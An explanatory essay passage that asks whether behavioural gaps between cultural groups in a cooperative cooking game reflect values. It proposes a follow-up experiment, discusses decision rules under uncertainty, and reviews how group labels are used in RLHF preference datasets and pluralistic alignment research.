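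The two transfer tests don't supply the missing evidence, because no people took part. An agent that earns 0.27 whenever its neighbor has money has more reason to donate than one that earns 0.08, whether the number came from kindness, carelessness or the share of men in the sample. The donation problem therefore shows that the agents can use their rewards in a new setting, but not that Latino participants would donate more than White participants. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and say that if people behaved differently from the agents, the AI would be "culturally misaligned".

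Rao told the University of Washington that he and his colleagues expect the approach to scale with the amount and variety of culture-specific data. Greater variety could help a good deal, but more data from the same kind of play would not show what causes the gap.

### A follow-up experiment

A new study could randomly assign players from both groups to either the original 60-second round or an untimed one. Players in the untimed round would each get twelve onions, so giving one away would still leave them with fewer to use. The investigator would recruit equal shares of men and women and include the bridge in the tutorial. After the game, she would ask players what it was about and who they thought the other chef was. Finally, each player would receive a small bonus and could privately give some of it to a stranger who had not asked for anything.

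The main explanations predict different results.

| Main cause of the original gap | Untimed kitchen | Private donation | Answers afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino players care more about the other person | Gap remains | Gap | Similar in both groups |
| The clock affected the groups differently | Gap closes | No gap | Similar in both groups |
| More White players saw a contest | Gap remains | No gap | More White players mention winning |
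| More Latino players follow a rule about answering requests | Gap remains | No gap | More Latino players mention being asked |

The gap may have several causes, in which case it would shrink but not close. The rule about answering requests may itself be a value, so the investigator should decide beforehand how to count it.

Suppose, purely hypothetically, that 110 Latino and 190 White players took part in the untimed version and the gap was 0.02 onions per soup. If sharing varied as much as in the original study, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance error) would be 0.0285. The investigator can then compare how likely a gap of 0.02 would be if the true gap were zero and if it were still 0.10:

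$$\frac{e^{-(0.02-0)^2/(2\times 0.0285^2)}}{e^{-(0.02-0.10)^2/(2\times 0.0285^2)}}\approx 40$$

The result would favor "no value difference" over "a gap of 0.10" by about 40 to 1. An investigator who had considered the value difference four times as likely as no difference would now consider no difference ten times as likely. This assumes that individuals vary equally in both groups. If she used each group's own standard deviation instead, the ratio would be about 24 to 1.

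Either ratio would be easy to misuse, because it compares only two possibilities. The same result would favor a true gap of zero over a true gap of 0.05 by only 1.4 to 1, so half of the original difference could well be real. The ratio also assumes that a difference in values would produce the same gap of 0.10 in the untimed game. If that game made nearly everyone generous, a gap of 0.02 would be weak evidence about values.

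The timed version is meant to show that the clock made the difference, which takes more data. If another 300 players played it and again showed a gap of 0.10, the change of 0.08 between the versions would have a standard error of 0.040, making the change barely statistically significant.

### What to do while the cause is unknown

A company may want to use the kitchen data before anyone has run this experiment. I think the safest rule for its system is to keep every reward function that fits the evidence, act when the same action is best under all of them, and ask or gather data when it isn't.

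A budgeting assistant that a company tunes to a culture should remind a Latino user about a donation she has already promised, whether Latino players cared more or were only more careless. Whether it should suggest that she give ten dollars more each month depends on which explanation is right. Suppose the suggestion benefits her by 3 units if the gap reflects values and harms her by 4 if it doesn't, and the assistant considers values 60 percent likely. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2, so an assistant that only averaged would make the suggestion. If it can ask her first, and the question annoys her by 0.5 units, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.3.

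A system that waits for every explanation to agree will never act, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem some explanation will always disagree. The designers therefore have to exclude absurd explanations by assumption, and they should state those assumptions. They can also ignore explanations that the checks have made very unlikely. If the remaining explanations still disagree and nobody is available to ask, the system can choose an action that is easy to undo, such as leaving the donation field blank.

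Ordinary confidence intervals cannot replace this rule. Liu and colleagues use them to make a chatbot more careful by generating several answers, estimating a range for each answer's reward, and picking the answer whose range has the highest lower end. A separate reward model, used as the judge, usually scored these answers slightly higher than those picked for the highest estimated reward. But the ranges describe uncertainty within one model of how people choose. If that model treats hurry as indifference, more data will narrow the ranges around the wrong number.

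The rule also requires the assistant to treat users as individuals. Knowing a new user's group helps the assistant very little, since it reduced errors by only 2 percent even in the game where the researchers measured the difference. The study's "Latino" label is also broad, covering anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there. What a user says about her own giving is much better evidence and should override any guess the assistant made from her group.

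### Which mistake costs more

A system that wrongly infers a difference in values stereotypes people. It might show White users fewer appeals for help because a program learned that White players share less. Those users would then have fewer chances to help, so data collected afterward would seem to confirm the mistake.

Wrongly denying a difference also harms people, because a system that ignores differences usually follows whichever group supplied most of the data. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied ratings of whether content such as chatbot replies and generated images is harmful. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight datasets reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. The researchers grouped countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight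 datasets, a rater's zone helped predict the ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics such as age and gender. They estimate that without adequate cultural representation, roughly 10 percent of the items would probably pass as safe even though people from some cultural background consider them unsafe.

In the same data, zones alone reduced the unexplained variation among raters by only about 5 percent on average. Both findings can be true. Suppose 100 people rate an image that mocks a religious ritual, and eight of the ten raters from one region find it harmful while nobody else does. The majority calls it safe by 92 to 8. If the regions agree about most other images, region will explain little of the overall variation, but the system will still fail that region's users whenever it shows them this image.

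A zone's raters may also rate more harshly in general, which could push borderline items past the threshold for "unsafe" even if their values are no different. The cause hardly matters to a company deciding whether to recruit more raters from that zone, since both explanations are reasons to hear from them. It matters more if the company wants to predict which new images those raters will object to.

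How sure a system should be before it acts on a supposed difference depends on which mistake is worse. If stereotyping a user does three times as much harm as overlooking a real difference, the system should assume a difference only when it is more than 75 percent sure. When the system is deciding whether to warn a user about content that might deeply offend, overlooking a real difference may be the worse mistake, and much weaker evidence would then be enough.

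### Group labels in preference data for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people compare a model's answers. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some collections of these comparisons record who the raters were. PRISM has about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, released by Meta, has about 15,000 from five.

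*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many such datasets assume the Bradley–Terry model, which is the cooking-game study's formula applied to two options. A developer who fits a separate reward model to each country's raters therefore attributes every difference between countries to values, as the cooking-game study did with its two groups.

The opposite assumption, that groups share the same values, leaves the same doubt. Liu and colleagues fitted one shared reward to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM and let raters differ only in "rationality". Raters in the United States and raters aged 55 to 64 came out as significantly more rational than the baseline group. They may have read the answers more carefully, or the shared reward may have been closest to their preferences. One way to find out would be to include comparisons where one answer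 is plainly wrong and see whether American raters also do better on those.

Raters may also interpret the task differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that a "helpful" answer may be an informative one to one rater and an emotionally supportive one to another. Each may answer consistently, so testing raters twice would not reveal the problem. They argue that if raters want different things, a developer may reasonably personalize the model, but if raters read the question differently, the developer should fix the question.

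*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that many disagreements arose because a prompt had two valid readings and each answer addressed a different one. Raters also use the 0-to-100 scale differently, and *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling their scores confuses these habits with reward.

Some raters may have no settled view. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows how much a dataset's apparent values can depend on which raters are kept, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. If one group worked under more time pressure, or in a second language, a consistency filter would remove more of its members, and the results would reflect other groups' views more. A developer should try giving inconsistent raters more time before removing them, and report how many raters each group loses.

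Group labels are still useful for prediction. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that uses raters' demographics and predicts their judgments well, especially on datasets where raters disagree a lot. A developer who only wants to predict how similar raters will judge similar content does not need to know why the groups differ.

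Group labels do not always matter, however. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments about what to do in everyday situations and found that raters' inclinations were much the same across all the demographic groups it recorded. Labels can also conceal disagreement within a group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, found substantial differences in preference within each of its five countries, while the language models' own answers were much alike. When all the answers on offer are similar, raters cannot show that they would have preferred something else, so a developer should check that the options differ before concluding that people in two countries want the same thing.

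### Learning from individuals instead

If people within a country differ so much, a developer can skip the country label and learn from each person. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) describes a system that learns a small set of shared reward functions from many people, then represents each person by the weight they give each function. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. The system then forms a jury of individual reward models, which rank the possible answers and vote.

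Freedman fixes the attention multiplier at 1 for everyone, so a distracted person will seem to have weak preferences. But the jury uses only each person's ranking. Uniformly low attention does not change that ranking, so a distracted person's vote counts as much as anyone's. Averaging the scores would have given that person less influence. Voting does not correct for habits or uneven attention, because these can change the ranking itself.

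When the system has too little data about one person, it can use data from people who have made similar choices. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort users into a few clusters by which robot movements they rate as good or bad, without using demographic labels. In tests with simulated users, this worked better than learning a separate reward for each user from a few noisy ratings. The clusters can still mislead, because people who rate carelessly in the same way may end up together. But a user in the wrong cluster can leave it by giving different ratings, while an ethnic label is harder to change.

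A chatbot can apply the same rule as the budgeting assistant. Suppose raters in one country chose longer answers to medical questions. They may like detail, or they may have taken "helpful" to mean thorough. Under either explanation, the chatbot should give accurate information and say when to see a doctor, so it should do that for everyone. The right length depends on which explanation is true, so the chatbot can start with a short answer and offer more. If a user from that country asks for only the short version, the chatbot should remember her request and ignore what the raters chose.
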